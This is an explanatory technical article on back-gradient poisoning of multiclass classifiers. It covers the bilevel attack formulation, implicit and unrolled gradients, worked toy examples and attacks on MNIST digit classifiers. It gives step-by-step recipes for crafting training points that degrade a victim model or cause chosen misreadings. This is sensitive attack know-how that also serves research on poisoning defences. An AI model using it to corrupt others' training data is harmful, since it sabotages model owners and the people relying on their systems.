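# Back-gradient poisoning of multiclass classifiers

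## Poisoning a classifier through its training data

Back-gradient poisoning is a method for computing training examples that damage a machine-learning classifier. An attacker adds a few of these examples to the data that someone else will use to train a model. To make each one, the attacker calculates how slightly increasing one of its numbers would change the trained model's errors, moves that number in the harmful direction, and repeats. The method is named for how it calculates this effect, by going backwards through the steps of the model's training. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) and used it on problems with more than two classes, which earlier optimised attacks had not covered.

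### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes a list of numbers describing something, called features, and returns one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the features are the brightness values of an image's 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. The classifier also has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as a vector w. Training means choosing w using labeled examples.

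Multiclass logistic regression is about the simplest classifier of this kind. It keeps one weight per pixel for every class. To score an image as a possible 3, it multiplies each pixel by the matching weight for class 3 and adds up the results. Ten classes with 784 weights each make 7,840 parameters, leaving aside the constant that many versions add to each score. A function called softmax then turns the scores s_1 to s_K into probabilities:

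P(class k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

The training objective is the sum of the log-loss over all training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to discourage the model from fitting noise in the data. Gradient descent searches for parameters w that make this objective small. It repeatedly computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the objective with respect to each parameter, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. For logistic regression the objective is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with a sensible step size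 approaches the minimum from any starting point. Gradient descent also trains neural networks, which stack many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear functions between them, but their objective is not convex, so there is no guarantee of reaching the lowest point.

Engineers keep some labelled data out of training to test how well a model does on new examples. The model's loss on this data is called the validation loss. An attacker can also use it to measure how much poisoning damages the model.

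### Attacks on the data

Poisoning takes place before the model is finished. Evasion, the better-known attack, alters an input to a finished model so that the model misreads it, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) likewise separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployed model. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker plants training images that carry a small mark and a label of the attacker's choosing, and later puts the same mark on any image they want the model to misread. Other data poisoning requires tampering only with the training data.

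A targeted poisoning attack makes the model wrong about a few chosen inputs, while an availability attack raises its overall error until the model is of little use. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call the second kind "indiscriminate" poisoning. In 2008, researchers demonstrated an availability attack on a spam filter by writing spam messages full of words that are common in ordinary mail. After training on these messages, the filter began to block legitimate ones.

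Attackers seldom have access to a company's database, but they may still be able to influence its training data. PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware, let users confirm or reject its verdicts, so a malicious user could submit wrong answers. Security firms also gather malware from honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable machines, so anyone who attacks a honeypot is supplying training data.

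Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They extend the goals in earlier researchers' scheme for two-class problems, because with more than two classes an attacker may want to cause any wrong answer (an error-generic attack) or particular wrong answers (an error-specific attack).

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and even the trained parameters. This is rarely realistic, but it shows the worst that could happen. There are two main cases of limited knowledge. An attacker who lacks the training data can collect surrogate data from a similar source. An attacker who has the data but does not know the learning algorithm, or cannot compute an attack on it, can train a surrogate learner, craft poisoning points against it, and hope that the damage transfers to the real one. According to Cinà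 and colleagues, most poisoning attacks on unknown models use this second approach.

An attacker's capability depends on how many points they can insert, what values the points' features may take, and who assigns the labels. These limits can decide the outcome of an attack. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes each PDF file by how often certain keywords occur in it, and caps the count at 20 per keyword. Without a cap, an attacker could change the model as much as they liked by adding enough keywords to a single file. Labels are harder to control. If an antivirus program labels the incoming files, the attacker has to build a file that the program will label as the attack requires.

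The size of an attack is its poisoning fraction, the share of poisoning points in the training set. When the attacker adds points, the total includes them, so adding 75 points to 300 clean examples gives a poisoning fraction of 75/375, or 20%.

### One problem inside another

Suppose the attacker adds a single poisoning point with features x_c and label y_c. The label stays fixed from the start, and the attacker may change only the features. Labels jump from one value to another and have no derivative, so fixing them makes the problem much easier. Let D_tr be the clean training data, D_val the clean validation data, L the loss and J the training objective. The attacker's problem is then:

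choose x_c to maximise L(D_val, ŵ),

where ŵ is the w that minimises J(D_tr ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, w).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. The attacker solves the outer problem, and the inner problem is the victim's ordinary training run on data that include the extra point.

The poisoning point does not belong to the validation set, and this shapes everything that follows. Changing a pixel of x_c does nothing to the loss on D_val directly. It changes the training objective, the changed objective has its minimum at slightly different parameters, and those parameters give different predictions on the validation examples. The whole effect runs through ŵ. (There are exceptions. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel keeps some training examples inside the finished model and compares new inputs with them, so a poisoning point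 can also act directly.)

No general method solves such problems quickly. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, point out that the problem is NP-hard in general, and non-convex for the attacker even when the victim's training is convex. It remains difficult even for two-class logistic regression. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, rewrote a close relative of the problem, in which the attacker's objective is the loss on the clean training data, for a solver that searches for the global optimum. They got much tighter upper limits on the damage any attack could do, but proving that a particular attack was the worst possible remained hard. Attacks they found by local search still hurt the classifier on most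 of their eight datasets.

Attackers therefore use gradient ascent. They start from some x_c, move it a step in the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest, and repeat until the gain becomes negligible. That direction is given by the poisoning gradient, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to x_c, which accounts for how x_c changes the trained model. Attackers could estimate this gradient by changing one feature at a time and retraining, but on MNIST each step would then require 784 extra training runs.

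### The implicit gradient

There is a neater way, if training has reached an exact minimum. At the bottom of the bowl the ground is level, so the gradient of the training objective with respect to w is zero at ŵ:

∇_w J(x_c, ŵ) = 0

(From here on J shows only the arguments that change.) This equation holds for every choice of x_c, provided that ŵ moves along to the new minimum. Its left side therefore does not change as x_c changes, and its total derivative with respect to x_c is zero. That derivative has two parts. One comes from x_c appearing in the objective itself: call it M, the matrix of mixed second derivatives of J, with a row for every feature and a column for every parameter. The other comes from the movement of ŵ. It is the matrix S = ∂ŵ/∂x_c, which holds the unknown responses of the parameters to the features, times the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect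 to the parameters. So

M + S H = 0, which gives S = −M H⁻¹.

The chain rule does the rest. If g is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters, the implicit gradient is

∂L/∂x_c = S g = −M H⁻¹ g.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Let w estimate an average by minimising half the sum of (w − x_i)². Nine clean numbers average 5, and the attacker adds a tenth, x_c = 7, so ŵ is 5.2. Let the validation loss be ½(w − 5)². Then M = −1, H = 10 (one for each data point) and g = 0.2, and the formula gives 0.02. Raising x_c to 7.1 should therefore add about 0.002 to the loss. Direct calculation gives 0.00205. With a thousand clean numbers, H would be 1,001 and the same change to x_c would barely affect the loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, interpret the inverse Hessian the same way, as a measure of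 how strongly the other training points resist a change.

For two-class logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, M = (m − y_c) I + m(1 − m) w x_cᵀ, where m is the model's predicted probability that the poisoning point is in class 1 and I is the identity matrix. If the model gives the point's label a probability near 1, both terms are close to zero and moving the point has almost no effect. If the label is wrong, m − y_c stays near plus or minus one. This is a good reason to start from a genuine example with its label flipped, as these attacks usually do.

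The derivation needs J to be smooth and H to be invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty λ‖w‖² meets both conditions. Costa and colleagues show that the penalty adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which guarantees an inverse and a single minimum.

In each iteration of the full attack, the attacker trains on the clean data plus the current point, computes the implicit gradient, and moves the point uphill along it. If this pushes a feature outside its permitted range (making a pixel darker than black, for example), the attacker sets it to the limit. With several points, the attacker usually adjusts them one at a time and makes more than one pass through the set.

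### The two-class attacks of 2012 to 2017

Four papers built attacks on this idea before the back-gradient appeared. The first was *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, and only the examples on or inside the margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine the solution. Biggio et al. derived the gradient from the machine's optimality conditions, assuming that no example changes its role during a small step. They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images. A single added point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These figures come from example runs on very small training sets, and the results varied a good deal across repeated runs. During the attack, the lower stroke of a 7 labeled as a 1 gradually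 straightened until the image looked like a 1.

Xiao and colleagues extended the approach to LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, three linear methods that penalise large weights differently. LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features as it learns. Its penalty has no unique derivative at zero, but the optimality condition determines the value the attack needs. Adding 75 poisoning points to 300 training files raised LASSO's error at detecting PDF malware from 2% to about 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. Randomly flipped labels did much less harm. The attack worked about as well with surrogate data as with the real training set. This matters more in practice than the size of the error, since an attacker can collect PDF files but can seldom read a victim's database.

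Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put such attacks into a general framework for learners with convex objectives, and used the implicit function theorem to state when the derivative exists. Their attacker instead tries to steer the model towards chosen weights while changing the data as little as possible, and alters existing examples rather than adding new ones. In one experiment the attacker wanted a logistic-regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from all 4,601 emails would achieve this with a change of 390 on their measure, while the optimised attack achieved it with a change of 232.

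For continuous features, Koh and Liang derived an equivalent formula for this gradient from influence functions, an old statistical tool for measuring how much a single observation affects an estimate. They tested it on Inception v3, a large image network, using 1,800 training images to teach it to tell dogs from fish. They froze every layer except the last, so training amounted to logistic regression on the frozen layers' features. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of those 591 (57%), changing one training image by an amount too small to see made the model misclassify the test image. Changing two images was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. Each test image had its own altered training set, so these are targeted attacks, and the 57% doesn't measure the damage from a single poisoned image. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become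 harder with more training data.

### What the implicit gradient costs

Muñoz-González and colleagues had a practical reason to freeze the layers. With p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. For logistic regression on ten digits, p = 7,840 and the matrix has about 61 million entries, which fits in a laptop's memory. But they also wanted to attack a small convolutional network, of the kind commonly used for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

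A shortcut removes most of this. Instead of inverting H, the attacker solves the single linear system H v = g and then computes −M v. The conjugate gradient method solves such a system by repeated guesses, and all it needs from H is its product with one vector z at a time. Two ordinary gradients supply that product, because H z is approximately

[∇_w J(ŵ + h z) − ∇_w J(ŵ)] / h

for a small number h. The computer never has to store H at all. In theory an exact answer may take p rounds, but in practice far fewer give a good approximation.

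Even with the shortcut, the formula assumes that the training gradient is zero. Real training stops when the gradient is small, and if it stops too early, the poisoning gradient can be wrong. The attacker therefore has to train to high precision at every step of the loop. This is inconvenient for logistic regression, but for a deep network even one such run may take too much computation, and engineers often stop training well before reaching a minimum.

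It is less clear how much the imprecision matters. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They added a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it usable, then predicted how removing single training examples would change the loss on a test image. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining. So the formula can tolerate some violation of its assumptions, at least when one example is removed from the training data of a tiny network. An attacker who takes many gradient steps needs the formula to be more accurate, because each step starts where the last one ended and errors can build up. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided assuming convergence by running training for a limited number of steps and differentiating through those steps.

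## How the back-gradient is computed

If an attacker fixes the number of gradient descent updates at T in advance, the training run is a function from the poisoning point to the final parameters w_T. The attacker can differentiate this function with the chain rule, which researchers call unrolling.

### From one update to T updates

Training starts from some w_0 and repeats

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w J(x_c, w_t)

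for t = 0 up to T − 1, where η is the step size. The poisoning point is part of the training data, so it has a hand in every update. It shifts w_1 directly. It shifts w_2 directly and also through w_1, and so on down the run. The poisoning gradient has to add up all of these effects.

Two matrices describe what happens in a single update. If w_t moves by a small amount, w_{t+1} moves by (I − ηH_t) times that amount, where H_t is the Hessian at w_t. If x_c moves, the update itself changes by −η times the corresponding change in the training gradient, which the mixed second derivatives M_t contain. (These are the H and M of the implicit gradient, now taken at each w_t along the way and not only at the optimum.)

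An attacker could multiply these matrices in the order of training, keeping track of how every parameter responds to every feature. For logistic regression on ten digits, that means carrying a table of 7,840 × 784 numbers, over six million, through every step. Multiplying in the opposite order takes much less computation, as *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) explains in an appendix. The validation loss is a single number, so working backwards from it requires carrying only one vector with as many entries as the model has parameters.

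Call that vector u. At each point of the backward pass it holds the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the parameters at that moment of training. A second vector, d, has one entry per feature and collects the poisoning gradient piece by piece. The complete attack on one poisoning point then goes like this:

1. Train for T steps on the clean data plus the current poisoning point, which gives w_T.
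2. Set u to the gradient of the validation loss at w_T, and set d to zero.
3. For t = T − 1 down to 0, obtain w_t, subtract η M_t u from d, and then replace u with u − η H_t u.
4. Move x_c a step in the direction of d, and project it onto the valid values, as in the earlier attacks.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the validation loss rises by less than some small threshold.

After step 3, d is the back-gradient. The attacker has to update d before u because the effect of x_c on w_{t+1} should be multiplied by the importance of w_{t+1}, not w_t. In an error-specific attack, step 2 uses validation examples with the labels the attacker wants, and step 4 moves x_c in the direction opposite to d to reduce the loss on those labels.

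### Two steps by hand

A model with one parameter illustrates every part of the back-gradient computation. The model predicts wx, with squared loss ½(wx − y)². The training set has a clean point (1, 1) and a poisoning point with x_c = 2 and y_c = −1, and J is the sum of their losses. The validation point is (1, 1), the step size is 0.1, and training starts at w_0 = 0. Without the poisoning point, w = 1 would fit both the clean point and the validation point perfectly.

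The training gradient is (w − 1) + x_c(x_c w + 1), which for x_c = 2 is 5w + 1. Two steps of training give

w_1 = 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1

w_2 = −0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.15.

The validation loss is ½(w − 1)², so u starts at w_2 − 1 = −1.15. The second derivatives are H = 1 + x_c² = 5 for every w, and M = 2x_c w + 1 = 4w + 1, which depends on the value of w at each training step.

| Going back to | M_t | u on arrival | Added to d (−0.1 × M_t × u) | u afterwards |
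|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 = −0.1 | 0.6 | −1.15 | 0.069 | −0.575 |
| w_0 = 0 | 1 | −0.575 | 0.0575 | −0.2875 |

The sum is 0.1265. Raising x_c from 2 to 2.01 and training for two steps again increases the validation loss by 0.00126, which matches this gradient. The gradient would be 0.0498 after ten training steps and 0.048 at full convergence.

When training fully converges, the trained parameter is (1 − x_c)/(1 + x_c²). Its lowest value is about −0.207, at x_c = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, and the attacker's gradient ascent from x_c = 2 ends there. If the largest valid feature value were 2.2, the projection in step 4 would stop x_c at 2.2.

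Gradient ascent raises the validation loss only from 0.72 to 0.7286 in this toy problem. Without poisoning the loss would be zero, so nearly all the damage comes from the starting point and its wrong label. One feature leaves little room for improvement, though an image with 784 features may leave more. Still, the small gain is a good reason to compare any optimised attack with plain label flipping.

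### Products instead of matrices

The backward pass never uses M_t or H_t on its own. It only uses their products with u, and an attacker can get both from ordinary gradients. The Hessian product comes from comparing the training gradient at two nearby settings of the parameters, as in the conjugate gradient method. The mixed product works in the same way, except that the gradient is taken with respect to the poisoning point's features:

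M_t u ≈ [∇_{x_c} J(x_c, w_t + h u) − ∇_{x_c} J(x_c, w_t)] / h

for a small number h. This asks for very little computation. The clean examples and the weight penalty don't contain x_c, so their contribution to this gradient is zero, and one pass of the single poisoning point through the model gives the answer. The matrix M for the convolutional network of more than 450,000 parameters would have had over 350 million entries.

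The formula is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how the attacker takes the difference. In the example above, the exact product at w_1 is 0.6 × (−1.15) = −0.69. With h = 0.01 the formula gives −0.664, which is 4% off. Taking one step forwards and one step backwards and dividing by 2h gives −0.69 exactly, because J is quadratic in w here. For other models, this two-sided difference still has a much smaller error than the one-sided difference with the same h. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, used two-sided differences throughout and found them accurate to several digits, even though each step of a backward pass builds on the last. Maclaurin and colleagues instead computed the products with automatic differentiation (software that applies the chain rule to a program), which doesn't need h.

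A forward step takes one gradient over the training set. A backward step takes about two, plus the mixed product, which adds very little computation. The poisoning gradient therefore takes a few times as much computation as the T training steps, however many features the poisoning point has.

### Where the method came from

Domke was working on images, not attacks. Some models produce their output by minimising a function. To clean up a noisy photograph, for example, the model searches for the image with the lowest "energy", a score that penalises both roughness and distance from the noisy original. Training such a model means adjusting the energy function so that the lowest-energy image is close to the desired one, which is a bilevel problem. Domke stopped the inner search after a fixed number of steps and differentiated through those steps. His procedure for plain gradient descent, which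 he called back-gd, is steps 2 and 3 of the recipe above with images in place of parameters. He also derived versions for gradient descent with momentum and for L-BFGS, a faster method that estimates curvature from recent gradients.

Maclaurin and colleagues applied the idea to model training so they could compute the derivative of the validation loss with respect to thousands of settings, such as a separate step size for every training step and a separate weight penalty for every parameter. Their formulas apply equally to training data, and one of their experiments is close to a poisoning attack. They started from ten blank images with the fixed labels 0 to 9 and adjusted every pixel so that a model trained on only these images would do as well as possible on 10,000 MNIST validation examples. An attacker would instead adjust the pixels to increase the validation loss, then mix the images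 with genuine data.

The 2017 paper credits both works with recomputing the earlier parameters during the backward pass instead of storing them. Maclaurin and colleagues do this, but Domke's back-gd uses the earlier iterates and has no step that recovers them. Maclaurin and colleagues describe his approach as caching every parameter vector. Domke considered the storage a minor issue because he intended to use few steps.

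### Running gradient descent backwards

Step 3 of the recipe requires each earlier w_t. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to avoid storing them. They state that many training procedures, including gradient descent with a fixed step size, can be traced back exactly, but this is true only in a limited sense.

To undo an update, the attacker has to find the w_t that satisfies

w_t − η ∇_w J(w_t) = w_{t+1}.

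The unknown w_t appears twice, once inside the gradient. In the example the gradient is 5w + 1, so the equation is easy to solve and gives w_t = 2(w_{t+1} + 0.1). This takes −0.15 back to −0.1, and −0.1 back to 0. For logistic regression or a neural network no such formula exists, so the attacker has to solve for w_t numerically.

The pseudocode in the 2017 paper skips this equation. It adds back the gradient at the later parameters, which are the ones the attacker has:

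w_t ≈ w_{t+1} + η ∇_w J(w_{t+1}).

In the example, the gradient at w_2 = −0.15 is 0.25, so this gives w_1 = −0.125 instead of the true −0.1. Another pass gives w_0 = −0.0875 instead of 0. The pseudocode also evaluates both second derivatives at the later parameters, whereas Domke's back-gd evaluates them at the earlier ones. Following the pseudocode exactly gives a poisoning gradient of 0.0748, about 40% below the correct 0.1265. Evaluating the second derivatives at the recovered w_1 and w_0 raises the result to 0.0949, which is still too low.

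The error is unusually large in the example because the step size is large for such a curved objective. Each recovery is off by about η² H ∇J, so halving the step size cuts the error in one step to a quarter. The error also vanishes as training converges, since ∇J goes to zero. The attacker can reduce the error further by repeating the calculation, each time taking the gradient at the newest estimate of w_t. In the example, the estimates of w_1 are −0.125, −0.1125, −0.10625 and so on, approaching −0.1. Getting within a ten-millionth takes about 19 rounds, though, and on a real problem each round is a full pass through the training data.

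*Can you Poison a Machine Learning Algorithm?* (Wongrassamee, 2017), a student project report by a co-author of the 2017 paper, gives the same backward step. Imperial College London released Matlab code for the attack on three small classifiers that separate the digits 1 and 7, but not for the ten-class problem. Pseudocode and code often differ in details like this, so the two printed versions don't show how the experiments recovered the earlier parameters.

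### What gets lost on the way down

If η times the largest curvature of J stays below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for the earlier w_t, so an attacker who solves it at each step can run gradient descent backwards in exact arithmetic. Larger steps can make the earlier w_t impossible to recover. With a step size of 0.2 in the example, one update takes w to w − 0.2(5w + 1) = −0.2, whatever w was before.

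Computers also round numbers. With the original step size of 0.1, every update halves the distance between w and the minimum at −0.2. After about 25 steps, the remaining distance is too small for a 32-bit number to represent, and the computer stores the same value as it would for many other starting points. Using 64-bit numbers only delays this until about step 54. Going backwards, undoing each update doubles any existing rounding error. Maclaurin and colleagues describe this as a deep problem rather than a technical nuisance, because a good optimiser is supposed to bring all starting points to the same place, which means losing the information about where it started.

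Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) state in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even stochastic gradient descent without momentum (gradient descent that uses a random batch of the data at each step) is not reversible, and that reversing training causes numerical problems in practice. They save some of the training states and recompute the others from those. Taken literally, their first claim is too strong for small steps and exact arithmetic, but for long training runs on a computer it is much closer to the truth than the claim in the 2017 paper.

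Momentum changes the picture because it gives training a second quantity to remember. Alongside w, the learner keeps a velocity v, a running average of past gradients. One update reads

v_{t+1} = γ v_t − (1 − γ) ∇_w J(w_t)

w_{t+1} = w_t + α v_{t+1},

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly old gradients fade, and α is the step size. The second line contains no gradient at all. Anyone who has the final w and v can subtract α v_{t+1} to get w_t, compute the gradient there, and then solve the first line for v_t:

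v_t = [v_{t+1} + (1 − γ) ∇_w J(w_t)] / γ.

With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the same example starts from w = 0 and v = 0. Two updates give w_1 = −0.1 and w_2 = −0.2, with a velocity of −0.5 both times. Reversing the second update gives the earlier weight, −0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. The gradient there is 0.5, so the earlier velocity is (−0.5 + 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. Reversing the first update returns both w and v to 0. Each reverse step is a direct, exact calculation. Plain gradient descent is the case γ = 0, and it can't be reversed this way because the velocity formula would divide by zero.

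Dividing by γ at each backward step multiplies the rounding errors in the velocity by 1/γ, and Maclaurin and colleagues report that the simple version "fails utterly" as a result. They fix this by saving the digits that the multiplication by γ throws away. They store v and w as integers, and when γ is one half, each multiplication drops a single binary digit, which they save. For example, halving 7 leaves 3 with a remainder of 1, and 3 × 2 + 1 restores the 7. For other values of γ they use a more elaborate scheme that stores only the information lost, which is 0.15 bits per parameter per step at γ = 0.9 and 0.029 bits at γ = 0.98. Storing a 32-bit number each time would take about 200 and 1,000 times as much memory, respectively.

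Gradient descent with momentum can be reversed exactly with a little extra storage, but the same method does not work for plain gradient descent, which the back-gradient attack reverses.

### Time and memory

The problems of 2017 were small enough that the attack did not need to avoid storing the training steps. A network with 450,000 parameters takes 1.8 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing a copy at each of 60 steps takes 108 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. For logistic regression on ten digits, the total is under 2 megabytes. Storing the steps requires no extra gradients or equation solving and gives the exact answer.

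Storing the parameters from every update becomes an obstacle with bigger models and longer runs. Maclaurin and colleagues considered a model with about a gigabyte of parameters trained for tens of thousands of updates, for which the stored parameters would fill tens of terabytes.

The back-gradient attack saves time mainly because it needs neither a linear system nor, in principle, a long training run. Wongrassamee timed the computation of single poisoning gradients on three two-class problems, comparing the back-gradient with the implicit gradient computed by the conjugate gradient method. The back-gradient was faster on ransomware (400 features) and MNIST digits (784 features) but slower on spam (54 features). Its time also grew more slowly as he added training examples. Three datasets are too few to establish how either method scales, and the timings depend on the number of steps chosen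 for each. On the spam data, the two methods raised the error of linear classifiers by about the same amount, so where both can be used, the choice depends mostly on speed.

Training the classifier takes more computation than the back-gradient does. For the ten-digit classifier, Wongrassamee lists 20 ascent steps for each poisoning point, and 400 training steps and 60 backward steps for each ascent step. Crafting 60 points one after another therefore takes 480,000 training steps and 72,000 backward steps. An attacker could avoid most of these steps by moving all the points together after each training run. When Wongrassamee tried this, the result matched one-at-a-time crafting on MNIST and was worse on the other two datasets, though he suspected that his settings for it were poor.

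### What truncation does to the gradient

Cutting training off at T steps doesn't make the back-gradient inexact. With the true w_t, it is the exact derivative of the validation loss after T steps. The question is whether that is the loss the attacker should care about, because the victim will usually train for longer. The toy example shows how far the two can differ:

| Training steps T | Gradient through T steps |
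|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1100 |
| 2 | 0.1265 |
| 3 | 0.1116 |
| 5 | 0.0761 |
| 10 | 0.0498 |
| Convergence | 0.0480 |

Early in training, when the model is far from its final state, the updates depend strongly on x_c. The mixed derivative M is 1 at w = 0 and only 0.2 at the minimum. Later updates gradually reduce this early influence. After ten steps little of it remains, and the gradient is within 4% of the converged value.

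Truncating the gradient also changes where the attacker's ascent ends. With T = 2, ascent from x_c = 2 stops at about 2.87 instead of 2.414. If the victim then trains to convergence, the validation loss is 0.7229, and the attacker has achieved only about a third of the possible increase over the starting point. With T = 10, the ascent ends within a thousandth of the best point.

This was not a problem for Domke, because his models used the same small number of steps to make predictions, so the gradient of the truncated search was the right one. He also had practical reasons to fix the number of steps. If the search stops at a set level of accuracy instead, the number of steps can jump as the inputs change, which can make the result jump too, and then there may be no derivative to take. The implicit gradient also needed careful tuning. On a small image-denoising task, he tried accuracy thresholds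 from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁴ was the loosest that did not lead to poor solutions. The truncated methods did worse than the implicit gradient with only a few steps, but with 15 steps the momentum and L-BFGS versions gave similar results with much less computation.

The victim, not the poisoning attacker, chooses the number of training steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that a reduced number of iterations is enough to estimate the gradient accurately, and set T to 200 for a small neural network and to between 60 and 100 for linear classifiers. In their description, T is both the number of training steps and the number of backward steps. For the ten-digit classifier, Wongrassamee's report instead gives 400 training steps with a step size of 0.5 and 60 back-gradient steps with a step size of 0.2. A backward pass with a different step size cannot be retracing the training run, so it seems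 to start from a nearly finished model and take 60 steps back from there.

This is less odd than it sounds. If w is already at the minimum ŵ, undoing an update leaves it where it is, so M and H stay the same throughout the pass. K backward steps then produce

d = −M [η I + η(I − ηH) + … + η(I − ηH)^{K−1}] g,

where g is the gradient of the validation loss at ŵ. As K grows, the sum in brackets approaches H⁻¹, provided that η is not too large, and d approaches −M H⁻¹ g, the implicit gradient. In the example the contributions are 0.024, 0.012, 0.006 and so on, which add up to 0.048. Two backward steps from the minimum give 0.036 and ten give 0.04795. Here a short pass underestimates the gradient, whereas cutting training itself short overestimated it.

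Used this way, the back-gradient approximates the implicit gradient without solving a linear system. Because w hardly moves, the reversibility problem also disappears, and even the approximate step in the pseudocode does no harm. However, the attacker still has to train almost to convergence. For a small neural network, Wongrassamee lists 400 training steps and 200 backward steps on two of the three datasets, all with a step size of 0.1. The backward pass therefore covers only the second half of the run and leaves out any earlier effect of x_c.

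The number of backward steps matters most in directions where the training objective is nearly flat. The implicit gradient divides by the curvature, so it gives a direction with curvature 0.01 a weight of 100. Sixty backward steps of size 0.2 cannot give any direction a weight above 60 × 0.2 = 12, and they give this one about 11. Truncation therefore reduces the contribution of parameters that the training data barely determine. This makes the calculation stable, and it works even where H has no inverse. But if the victim trains for long enough, a poisoning point could have a large effect on those parameters, and the attacker's gradient would largely miss that effect.

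Adding more steps does not always improve the result. When Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps and varied the step size, the final loss changed smoothly at small step sizes but erratically at large ones. In the erratic region, the gradient was still a correct derivative, but it reflected only the local slope of the loss, not its overall trend. They started their searches from small step sizes and stopped when the gradient began to grow.

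## Ten classes of handwritten digits

A two-class classifier can get an example wrong in only one way, but a digit classifier can misread an 8 as any of nine other digits, and an attacker may care which. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the term "error specificity" for whether the attacker wants particular errors (an error-specific attack) or any errors (an error-generic attack).

Error specificity is independent of which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. An attacker could want a bank's software to misread one customer's handwriting in any way, or to read every customer's 8s as 3s. Papers use the names for these attacks inconsistently. Wongrassamee, for example, calls an attack "targeted" when it aims at a chosen wrong digit.

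### Two objectives

The error-generic attacker solves the bilevel problem as before, choosing x_c to maximise L(D_val, ŵ), the validation loss with the true labels. The error-specific attacker instead minimises L(D'_val, ŵ), where D'_val contains the same images with the labels the attacker wants the model to give. The inner problem is the same in both attacks.

The two objectives can pull in opposite directions. Suppose there are three classes (8, 3, and one for everything else), and poisoning changes the model's probabilities for an image of an 8 as follows:

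| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 8 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of another digit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Loss with the label 8 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Loss with the label 3 | 1.20 | 2.30 |

The model now misreads the image, so the error-generic attacker has succeeded. The attacker who wants a 3 is worse off than before, because the loss on that label has almost doubled. A change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 would lower the loss on the label 3 to 0.94 but would not help the error-generic attacker. This conflict cannot arise with only two classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one always raises the other.

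The error-specific attacker can also keep some of the true labels in D'_val. If the 8s are labeled 3 and the other digits keep their own labels, the attacker is looking for a model that misreads 8s as 3s and otherwise works normally, so its owner is less likely to notice the attack. An attacker who does not care how the model classifies the other digits can leave them out of D'_val.

### How one pixel acts on every class

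For multiclass logistic regression, the mixed derivative M used in the backward pass has a simple formula. If the vector w_k holds the weights for class k, the score for that class is s_k = w_k · x. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to class k for the poisoning point, and let y_k be 1 for the class on the point's label and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the log-loss with respect to s_k is p_k − y_k, so the poisoning point adds

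(p_k − y_k) x_c

to the training gradient for w_k.

To get M, the attacker differentiates this expression with respect to x_c, which appears in it twice, once as the factor x_c and once inside p_k. Raising feature i slightly changes every score, and softmax turns these changes into a change in p_k at the rate p_k (w_{k,i} − w̄_i). Here w̄ is the average of the weight vectors, weighted by the probabilities p. The product rule then gives one block of M for each class:

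M_k = (p_k − y_k) I + p_k (w_k − w̄) x_cᵀ.

On MNIST, M consists of ten such blocks side by side, so it has 784 rows and 7,840 columns. The formula reduces to the two-class version when there are two classes and one weight vector is fixed at zero.

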